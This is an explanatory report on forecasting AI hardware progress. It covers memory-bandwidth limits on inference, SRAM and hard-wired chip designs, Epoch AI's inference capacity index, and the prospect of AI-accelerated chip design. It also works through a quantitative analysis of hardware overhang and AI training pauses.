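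The claim that operations aren't comparable is partly right, since Total Processing Performance corrects only roughly for differences in number length. Advocates of separate forecasts also cite FuriosaAI, saying that each operation on its chips does more computation per unit of data because the chips work on larger blocks of numbers than a GPU's matrix circuits do. This example is less convincing, because both chips perform the same additions and multiplications. They differ in how often they reuse a number after fetching it, which affects how close they get to their peak speeds.

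### The roofline model

The roofline model describes how memory limits a chip's speed:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte the chip fetches from memory. When this number is low, the arithmetic units wait for data, and adding more of them doesn't make the program faster.

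Take a model with 50 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. At 8 bits each, they fill 50 GB. To write one token, the chip has to read all 50 GB, and it can't start on the next token until it has finished. Nvidia's B200 has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, according to Hart (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*, so its limit for one user is

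8 × 10¹² bytes per second ÷ 5 × 10¹⁰ bytes per token = 160 tokens per second

At two operations per weight, generating 160 tokens a second takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 0.4% of the B200's 8-bit peak of roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁵. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would still generate 160 tokens a second.

Developers can get around this limit by dividing the weights among several chips that read in parallel. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights.

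Serving many users together helps more, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for everyone. In this example, a B200 would need about 280 users at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and in theory it would then write 45,000 tokens a second in total. In real systems, raising the total slows the output each user gets. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a November 2026 benchmark in which a Vera Rubin system handling five simultaneous requests wrote 161 tokens a second for each. With 1,536 requests, it wrote 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user got only 32 a second and often waited several seconds for the first token.

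Nvidia's H200 provides a natural test of the model, because it has the same die as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Faster arithmetic can't explain this gain, and memory bandwidth, which is about 1.4 times the H100's, can explain only part of it. The rest probably comes from memory capacity. At 8 bits per parameter, the Llama model fills 70 GB of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves little room for serving several users at once.

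Memory capacity matters even more for AI agents, which build up long contexts. A model caches intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and each agent needs its own cache. Suppose each cache takes 10 GB, which is plausible for a context of a few hundred thousand tokens. A B200 has about 190 GB of memory, so after loading the 50 GB of weights it has room for 14 agents. It must read all 190 GB to write one token for each of them, which limits it to 42 tokens a second per agent and about 590 in total, far below the 45,000 its arithmetic units could theoretically support.

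Reading a prompt is different because the chip fetches each weight once and, with a 10,000-token prompt, uses it 10,000 times. In the same example, the B200 would spend about 0.006 seconds reading weights and at least 0.2 seconds on arithmetic, so FLOP/s is a good measure for this task. A chip's ranking can therefore change with the length of the prompt, the length of the answer and the number of users.

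### Chips that keep the weights close

The most direct way to raise bandwidth is to keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory built into the logic chip. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than the stacked memory (HBM) beside a GPU, so each chip holds much less data.

Groq, a chip company unrelated to xAI's Grok models, built its processors this way. Its first chip has about 230 MB of SRAM and an estimated bandwidth of 80 TB/s, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Its current version, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, according to youngju (2026).

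The table repeats the calculation for these chips. The last column assumes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token, because many large models now use only a fraction of their weights at a time.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit for one user | Chips to hold 50 GB | Chips to hold 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 160 tokens/s | 1 | 6 |
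| Groq, first chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 1,600 tokens/s | 218 | about 4,350 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 420,000 tokens/s | 2 | 23 |

The limits assume that when a model needs several chips, each chip holds some of the model's layers and the chips work one after another. If all 218 Groq chips could read their share of every layer at once, the limit would rise to about 350,000 tokens a second. But the chips would then have to exchange results after every layer, and this communication would slow them down long before they reached that speed. The Cerebras limit is just as theoretical, because something else becomes the bottleneck once bandwidth stops being one. In 2025 the company advertised speeds in the low thousands of tokens a second.

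Reaching these speeds takes a lot of silicon. A WSE-3 has about 57 times the area of a large GPU die and holds around 0.8 GB of SRAM per GPU-die-sized area, while a B200 has about 95 GB of HBM for each of its two dies. sgopaluni explains in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* that Cerebras can stream in weights from a separate storage unit when a model doesn't fit on the wafer. But that brings back much of the bandwidth problem. SRAM is also a poor match for agents with long contexts, because their caches take up space that the weights need.

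SRAM chips could still cause errors in a forecast of total computing power. They don't need HBM, one of the two main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025, so a forecast that caps production by HBM supply leaves them out. But they need so much more silicon for each model that wide use would move the shortage to logic wafers.

Buyers are taking these designs seriously. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and, by Peake's account, absorb its chip business. This suggests the leading GPU maker expects some inference to move to other designs, although the deal also removed a competitor. Cerebras now runs some of OpenAI's inference. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly in talks to buy chips from Fractile, another company that uses SRAM.

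Taalas, a startup, goes further and builds a single model into the chip's circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory, so the bandwidth limit no longer applies to them. In *Inference Blindness*, mtrajan credits a 24-person team in Toronto, apparently Taalas, with a chip that runs inference 100 times faster. Forecasters can't use that figure until they know which model the chip ran and what it was compared with. Even if the figure is right, a buyer needs new chips for each new model, and AI developers replace their best models every few months. Hard-wired chips therefore suit a model that stays useful for years, such as a small one that does a routine job in enormous volume.

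A less radical approach is to use different chips for different parts of the work. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025, uses one group of GPUs to process prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and another to generate answers, which takes mostly bandwidth. Each group can then do more useful work without any change in its peak speed. Splitting the work doesn't always help, though. TaiChi, a research system that Nexithon Technologies describes, served up to 40% more requests on time than the best setups that always or never split the work.

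### A profile for each architecture

Advocates of separate forecasts want analysts to keep a profile of each architecture. The profile would list what currently limits the architecture in chip design, manufacturing, and deployment in data centres, and track the money and research going into overcoming each limit. The analyst would then estimate how much removing each limit would improve performance, and how that would affect AI progress.

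The table gives rough profiles of four architectures. The constraints on GPUs, Groq and Cerebras come from the proposal, and the estimates in the last column follow from the figures above.

| Architecture | Main constraint | Stage | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Low utilization, and different needs for training and inference | Deployment | At most 2.5 times the output of a chip that now runs at 40% |
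| Groq | Little SRAM per chip | Design and manufacture | Ten times the density would cut 218 chips to 22 |
| Cerebras | TSMC's capacity to connect dies across a whole wafer | Manufacture | More systems, with no gain in the speed of each |
| Taalas | One model per chip | Design | Hard-wired chips could run frontier models |

Profiles like these help a forecaster judge which breakthroughs to watch for, which a curve fitted to past price-performance does not. Ordinary progress in manufacturing won't remove Groq's constraint, for example, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Stacking memory on top of the logic could remove it, so a commercial chip with stacked SRAM would be a good reason to revise the forecast.

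The profiles would also reveal assumptions in other forecasts. Projections of AI's electricity needs usually assume the efficiency of Nvidia's planned chips. If chips that compute in or beside memory, such as those from the startup d-Matrix, used much less power for the same work, the same power supply would support more AI than these projections imply. Legal thresholds based on peak speed or memory bandwidth also rest on assumptions about chip design.

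Deployment may be the hardest stage to forecast, because software and storage can change performance as much as a new generation of chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that when WEKA and Nebius moved agents' caches to shared flash storage in a test, a server with eight Nvidia B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as it did with HBM alone. This was largely because the server no longer had to recompute text it had already processed. WEKA sells storage, so it had an interest in the result, but a forecast based on the chip's specifications would have missed even a much smaller gain.

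### Epoch AI's index of inference capacity

Epoch AI has tried a simpler remedy, keeping one number but basing it on a realistic workload. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score depends on its arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its connections to other chips and its support for low-precision numbers.

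The choice of workload is reasonable. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial AI systems. The number of agents the world's chips can run is also more relevant to a risk estimate than the number of multiplications they can do.

The index changes the ranking of chips considerably. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's inference capacity but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Connections between chips explain part of the difference, since linking the GPUs in groups of 72 gives each one about 1.9 times the capacity it has in a group of eight. Memory explains much of the rest. The GB300 has 8 times the inference capacity of the H200, according to the Russian report, so the H200 must have about 3 times that of the H100, even though it does arithmetic no faster.

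In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to all the AI chips sold by the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Li estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s would have underestimated the growth in the number of agents that could run by almost half.

That interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not errors in the model of chip performance, which may be larger. When Epoch AI tested the model with Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If the index overstates every chip equally, the growth rate stays the same. But if it overstates only the Blackwell chips, which provide 73% of the estimated capacity, and does so by a factor of two, the growth would be about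 3-fold, not far above the 2.6-fold growth in peak speed.

Another benchmark suggests an error in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, counts how many coding agents a system can serve while keeping each one fast enough. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, or about 41 times as many, compared with 8 times in Epoch AI's model. Nvidia reports a gain of up to 20 times per megawatt on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis cautions that its own staff configured the H200, which might do better if Nvidia tuned it. The workloads also differ, since requests in this benchmark average about 27,000 tokens. The newer chip is ahead in both comparisons, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model, the context length and the speed each user expects.

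The gap between inference capacity and peak speed will probably not keep widening at this rate. Blackwell chips made up half of all peak computing power in mid-2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, even if they replaced all other chips, capacity per unit of peak speed would rise only about 1.5-fold more, less than it rose in the past year. The next generation may reverse the pattern. Epoch AI expects a Vera Rubin GPU to have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, but its 8-bit peak speed is about 3.5 times the GB300's, so FLOP/s would overstate the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin after understating the one from the H100 to Blackwell.

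Memory has lagged behind arithmetic before. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers chips from before the current boom, found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, speed would grow 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 5-fold. Manufacturers have since raised bandwidth much faster, from 3.35 TB/s in the H100 to about 22 TB/s in Rubin. A forecaster can allow for such changes by projecting arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity separately for the leading GPUs, which takes much less work than profiling every architecture.

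### The cost of more detail

More profiles also require more guesses. For each architecture, a forecaster has to estimate how fast it will improve, when engineers will remove its main constraint, and how many buyers will switch to it. None of these has a long record to extrapolate from. Nagy and colleagues also found, with the law that combined time and production, that extra detail doesn't always help. The proposed profiles haven't been tested that way, because their designers are still working out the method and haven't published forecasts with it.

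Profiles can also make forecasters too confident that the architectures they track will matter. Dozens of AI chip designs are in serious development, but Peake counts only four types that have reached real deployment: GPUs, the closely related TPU and Trainium designs, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's processors. Much of the work on profiles would go into chips that never sell in large numbers.

A different response is to look for a better universal unit. One candidate, based on information theory, measures how much an operation reduces uncertainty about its output. Multiplying by a known zero would count as zero, and the unit could in principle apply to analog and photonic chips as well as digital ones. But the measurement depends on the data a program processes, and resolving more uncertainty doesn't necessarily make an AI system more capable.

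Market share is a simple way to decide when an architecture needs its own forecast. Suppose a new chip does ten times as much inference per dollar as a GPU and takes 5% of spending. Total inference capacity would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times what GPUs alone would provide, roughly equal to one extra year of progress. At 1% of spending, the gain would be only 9%, well within the error of any GPU forecast. A new chip can also affect speed more than total capacity. A few thousand very fast chips would add little to the world's computing power, but they could let one company run its most important agents many times faster than anyone else's.

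Advocates of separate forecasts concede that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028, and that extending the GPU trend until then may not cause large errors. Their method would matter most for the 2030s, but the constraints they can list today may have changed by then, so the profiles would need regular updates to be more useful than the single curve.

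## The case that AI will speed up chip progress

Every forecast so far assumes that people will keep doing the research behind new chips. If AI systems took over much of that work, past rates of progress could be a poor guide, because research would no longer depend on how many engineers companies can hire. Better chips would also let more AI systems run, and those systems could design still better chips.

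Part of this loop has existed for decades, since engineers already use computers to design computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives chips that power better chip-design tools as an example of a feedback loop in earlier technology. Progress stayed roughly exponential, but people were still the scarce input, and the loop could be much stronger if AI could do their work.

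### Three feedback loops

Forethought separates three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and other ways to get more from existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

The table gives Forethought's estimates of how far each loop could go, along with rough delays. It also shows how long each loop would take at the growth rates used earlier: 10× a year for algorithms, 1.49× for chip price-performance and 1.65× for chip production.

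| Loop | Delay before an improvement takes effect | Room left | Time to use it up at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Days, or months if it needs a new training run | 12 OOMs | 12 years |
| Chip technology | Two to four years for a new chip | 6 OOMs | 35 years |
| Chip production | Two to four years for a new factory | 5 OOMs | 23 years |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought supposed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one in the brain, the model would be 5 OOMs less efficient than a person. Better data than people learn from and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The 5-OOM gap is already doubtful. At 5× annual growth from Grok 4, frontier training runs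 would reach only about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. If models of that size are as capable as the GPT-6 Forethought imagined, the gap is 1.4 OOMs smaller.

The chip technology figure comes from Landauer's limit, and only about 2 of the 6 OOMs are available to CMOS. The production figure starts from Forethought's estimate that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over 5 OOMs.

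An intelligence explosion is AI progress that becomes very fast because of such loops. Forethought describes three kinds. A software explosion needs only the first loop and could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips and could reach 18 OOMs. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops and could reach 23 OOMs, or about 32 if solar panels in space captured all the Sun's energy. These totals leave out human constraints such as regulation. They also describe how far progress could go, not how quickly, and speed matters more when estimating risk in a particular year.

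### When progress accelerates

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software, but it works equally well for chips:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as computation per dollar, so the left side is its proportional growth rate. E is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

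The returns parameter is r = λ/β. Over the long run, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of the technology.

Suppose AI does all the research, and every improvement in A lets proportionally more AI researchers run. Then E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up as the technology improves if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

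| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 years | 0.33 | 0.19 | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 years | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 years | 1.33 | 1.53 | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 | 8 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, an infinite number of doublings would take less than three and a half years. Physical limits rule that out, but the equation shows how sharply the outcome depends on r. A lower λ leaves the threshold for r at 1 but makes the acceleration gentler. For example, with r at 5 and λ at 0.5, the second doubling takes 0.76 years.

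The 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records of research effort and results. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. Epoch's median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, are above 1, but they are based on much sparser data.

Software that falls just short of the threshold might pass it with help from chips. If AI did the research on both, improvements in either would increase the number of AI researchers, and progress would accelerate whenever the two values of r added up to more than 1. With software at 0.83, any value above 0.17 for chips would be enough. Epoch AI also concludes that the conditions for an explosion are much stricter for software alone than for software and hardware together.

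Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation they call simple, AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads through research tasks fast enough, which leaves open whether it can spread that fast in an industry that depends on factories.

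### How hard chip research has become

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their data imply a high value of r, although people often cite them as a sign that chip progress is running out. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r is about 5.

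Other estimates for chips are also well above 1. The same paper's data on productivity in the semiconductor industry imply about 2.5, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used a value near 5 for hardware. For the whole US economy, Bloom's estimate is only about 0.32.

If r is 5, research effort has to grow only about 8% a year to keep price-performance improving by 49% a year. AI could supply that much extra effort long before it could replace chip engineers. But there are good reasons to think 5 is too high for this purpose.

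Bloom and colleagues counted "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their measure therefore includes spending on laboratories, equipment and test wafers, which AI can't replace by thinking faster. Epoch AI raises a similar problem for software, where progress may depend on experiments as well as ideas.

Transistor counts may also make the record look too good, because they have grown more slowly since. If transistor density improved only 1.25× a year while research effort kept growing at its old rate, r would be a little above 3. It would presumably keep falling as transistors approached their physical limits. The evidence on r still favours acceleration. The stronger doubts are about whether AI can do the research and how long better chips take to arrive.

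### What AI has done in chip design so far

The best-known example of AI-assisted chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. It arranges the large blocks of a chip using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and reward. The researchers said it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

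Other specialists disputed this. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego reported that older methods and commercial software generally did as well or better in its tests. Google replied that the group hadn't first trained AlphaChip on other chips, as the original method required, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* did not retract the AlphaChip paper, and published an addendum to it in 2024. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, and that AlphaChip's layouts for the 2024 generation had 6.2% less wiring than those of human experts. Outsiders can't check that comparison, since Google's designs are confidential. If the comparison is right, AlphaChip saves engineers' time but adds little to the speed of the chips. Two of AlphaChip's creators have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of the design process.

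Nvidia claims a larger time saving. Each new manufacturing process needs its own library of standard cells, the small circuits designers use to build everything else. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*, Bill Dally said at the company's 2026 conference that converting the 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months. He said Nvidia's NVCell program now does it overnight on one GPU, with better results.

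The saving is real, but it isn't new. Dally said much the same in 2022 about an earlier version of the program, which Neowin reported handled 92% of the cells in a few days. Nvidia's 2023 paper on NVCell 2, by Ho, Ho and colleagues, gives firmer evidence that the program works. The program produced 98.9% of the cells without rule violations, and 13.9% of the cells were smaller than their counterparts in an industrial library.

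The work saved is also a small part of designing a chip. Eight people working for ten months is 80 person-months, and Nvidia has to do this task only once per manufacturing process, not for every chip. A team of 300 spending two years on a chip would put in 7,200 person-months, about 90 times as much. Dally says in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that AI is still "a long way" from designing chips without people.

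Verkor, a startup, says its AI agents have already designed a complete processor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that a system built on general-purpose language models went from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours. They compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The processor is a basic design of the kind students build, and it covers 2,809 square micrometres without its caches. An H100 is about 290,000 times larger. The layout also uses ASAP7, a simulated process for academic research, so no factory could manufacture it as it stands.

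The agents sometimes treated a hardware description, in which everything happens at once, like a program that runs line by line. They also sometimes produced a much slower processor when they had no explicit target for instructions per cycle. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that an updated version of the company's system took 80 hours on a harder task, designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's cache. Google had announced TurboQuant only six weeks earlier. The agents laid out the accelerator for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. Because Verkor had few simulation servers, the only test that ran through all of a small language model's layers used a context of 64 tokens. If such designs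 hold up under fuller testing, chips could follow changes in AI methods much more closely than they do now.

The strongest published evidence comes from a university study, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026), which gave AI agents an open-source processor core that people at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. The agents proposed changes, wrote them into the design and received measurements of speed and area from a test environment they couldn't alter. In less than a month, they made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs while increasing its area by 33%. The result covers 30 trillion simulated instructions, so the agents probably didn't just exploit a weak test.

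It is less clear how much of this gain carries over to modern chips. The 2.34× figure assumes manufacture on a 130 nm process more than twenty years old. On a commercial 16 nm process, the slowest signal path, which sets the clock speed, was about 14% longer than in the original. With the 85% gain in instructions per cycle, that gives a speedup of about 1.6×. The agents couldn't optimize for the newer process because its technical details are confidential. A company with legal access to those details could do so, and Chen and colleagues call for open design data partly so that outsiders can make progress too.

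Catching up is also easier than leading. The agents took their features from earlier research, much of which commercial processors already use, and nobody has shown agents improving Nvidia's best design by anything close to 60%. More thinking wouldn't have sped up the work much, because each round took 41 hours near the end, and Cui and colleagues found that simulating and testing the design took up most of that time. The testing was worthwhile, because when the agents pursued only instructions per cycle, they raised it by 74% but made the slowest path 2.5 times as long, which left the processor about 30% slower overall.

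### What faster design can't shorten

Krishna and colleagues expect teams with such tools to finish the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months, down from 18 to 36, though this is a developer's forecast about its own product. If it came true, a design that used to take 24 months might take 4. If manufacture, testing and the start of volume production took another 12 months, the total would fall from 36 months to 16, and faster design alone could not bring it below 12.

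Those 12 months are mostly physical work. A wafer spends around three months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps, and packaging and testing take weeks more. A mistake can mean starting again with new masks, the patterns used to print the chip. A set of masks for TSMC's 2 nm process costs an estimated $30 million or more. Engineers can't send out a correction as they would for software, so they check designs exhaustively before production. Customers then test the parts themselves. Samsung reportedly spent more than a year getting one generation of its high-bandwidth memory approved for Nvidia's chips.

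Research on manufacturing has the same problem, because engineers often have to process wafers to find out whether a change works. AI could choose better experiments and interpret the results faster, but it would still have to wait for them. Chip design is less constrained, and design choices such as using numbers with fewer bits account for nearly 80% of the growth in Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's inference speed. But the choices that contributed most have limited room for further improvement, so AI would have to find new ones.

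Expanding production takes longer still. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Advanced factories also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML makes them, and it relies on specialized suppliers for the mirrors and lasers. AI might speed up planning and construction, but the chip production loop would at first depend on the existing supply chain.

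Cheaper design could change which chips companies make before it changes how fast the best ones improve. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading-edge chip at over $400 million, or over $40,000 per chip if 10,000 are made. If the masks were the only large cost left, that would fall to about $3,000 per chip. Companies could then justify making chips for one model or one narrow task at much lower volumes, which strengthens the case for watching architectures other than the GPU.

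The delays also weaken the growth equation's prediction that growth will become infinite in a finite time. In the equation, a better chip adds to research effort immediately, but a real chip adds nothing until someone has made and installed it, and then only in proportion to its share of the machines in use. With any fixed delay between design and use, growth can still accelerate, but it remains finite at all times.

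*AI 2027* forecast only a small speedup from AI. Dean expected the average new AI chip at the end of 2027 to perform 2.4 times as much computation per unit of area as an H100, compared with 2.2 times if AI made no difference. That 9% gain equals less than four months of progress at his usual rate of 1.35× a year, even though the scenario has about a million copies of superintelligent AI running at 50 times human thinking speed by then. Dean expected companies to direct most of this AI labor elsewhere, and most of the hardware gain to come from chips specialized for inference.

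The effect could become much larger in the 2030s. Suppose AI doubled the research effort going into chips at the start of 2028, and the results took two years to reach buyers. Price-performance at the start of 2030 would be no higher than the trend. If r is 5, by 2032 it would be about 2 times the trend with λ at 1, or about 1.4 times with λ at 0.5. Doubling only the design work, while experiments and factories stayed the same, would raise price-performance less.

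## Whether unused computing power makes sudden jumps more likely

Faster chip design can't by itself cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because new chips take years to reach data centres. A jump could come much sooner if the computing power for it already existed. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, a term they use for two different situations.

*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, describes a situation in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems when developers finish the software. Owners could switch their chips to the new system, and one powerful AI would quickly become many. If the software instead arrives while it is still expensive to run, powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

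AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean that developers could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by training with more compute, but a law or some other restraint stops them. Having enough chips to run many copies of a system is a deployment overhang, while having room to train a larger one is a training overhang.

A deployment overhang probably exists already. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The total is about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the minimum speed Epoch assumes users want, the chips could run up to 570 million copies with the short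 prompts or 14 million with the long ones. If someone found a way to make a model of this size far more capable, the hardware to run millions of copies would already exist.

Better software increases this overhang. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If better chips account for 1.49× of that drop and software for the rest, the same chips can run almost nine times as many copies of an equally capable system a year later.

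### Why a jump could raise risk

When capabilities grow steadily, developers get some warning from each model about the next. Testers find a model's failures while it is still too weak to do much damage, and developers can fix their safeguards before training something stronger. A jump skips the models in between, so safeguards designed for a weak system may not get a real test until they are used on a dangerous one.

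A deployment overhang makes a fault that testers missed more severe, because copies of a model share its flaws and the fault could appear in millions of places at once. An overhang could also eliminate the period shortly before AI becomes very dangerous. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable in this period, when safety researchers have strong models to study and governments have clearer evidence to act on.

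The two kinds of overhang partly offset each other. The policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that larger models need more computation to run as well as to train. A developer that used a training overhang to build a much larger model could therefore run fewer copies of it on the same chips.

### The argument about pauses

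Most of the debate is about whether pausing AI development would create a training overhang. Suppose governments banned training runs larger than today's for several years. Chips would keep improving, and companies might keep installing them. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models and make years of progress in months. Some people conclude that a pause could be worse for safety than steady progress.

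AI Impacts describes two simple models of what would happen after a pause. In one, developers catch up with where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two.

A jump also requires the restraint to end suddenly. A ceiling on training compute might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, a government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, or developers might find a way around it. But if the government raised the ceiling gradually, there would be no jump, no matter how many chips had accumulated.

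Critics of the overhang argument say that a pause would also slow the growth of everything needed for a jump. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, argues that a pause would lead to less chip research, less investment in factories and fewer people entering the field. One reader objected that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, so companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. Whether this objection holds depends on how much chip demand comes from training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including for inference. A cap on training would thus leave most demand in place at first, though demand might weaken later if models stopped improving.

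Developers can stockpile chips more easily than experience with large training runs. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Suppose that after a pause, a developer increased its training compute 25-fold, taking two fivefold steps of four months each to check its methods along the way. This would take eight months, compared with the two years the same growth takes now, but it would leave some time to test the model between steps.

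A pause might be worthwhile even if it led to a real jump. The essay points out that a pause gives people more time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. An overhang makes things worse on balance only if studying progressively stronger models is essential for safety and developers use up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have passed through the same levels. But a pause also lets weaker developers catch up with the leaders, so more companies could be racing when it ends.

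### A two-year pause in numbers

Training compute for frontier models has grown 5× a year. Over two years, that trend would multiply it by

5² = 25

Price-performance has grown 1.49× a year. A developer that waited two years and then spent the same amount on a training run could use only

1.49² ≈ 2.2

times as much compute as before. Better chips alone therefore provide less than a tenth of the growth that the pause interrupted.

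The rest depends on whether chips accumulate during the pause. The table assumes that the largest training run uses the same share of the world's AI chips, for the same length of time, before and after the pause. It also assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.5× a year, the same rate as sales, and that no chips wear out. The last column shows how long after the pause developers would take to reach 25× today's level if growth resumed at 5× a year. This is also the length of the delay, because without a pause they would have reached that level just as the pause ended.

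| What happens during the pause | Jump when it ends | Remaining time to 25× |
|---|---|---|
| Run budgets stay flat and chips improve | 2.2× | 1.5 years |
| World spending on new chips stays flat | 3.8× | 1.2 years |
| Computing power sold keeps growing 2.5× a year | 6.3× | 0.9 years |
| Developers catch up completely | 25× | None |

In the first case, the pause delays dangerous systems by a year and a half, but developers pass through the intermediate levels in 1.5 years instead of two, which leaves half a year less to work with those models. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably accept that exchange. In the third case, the delay and the time left to study intermediate models are both less than a year. Complete catch-up is the worst result for safety because there is no delay and there are no intermediate models to study.

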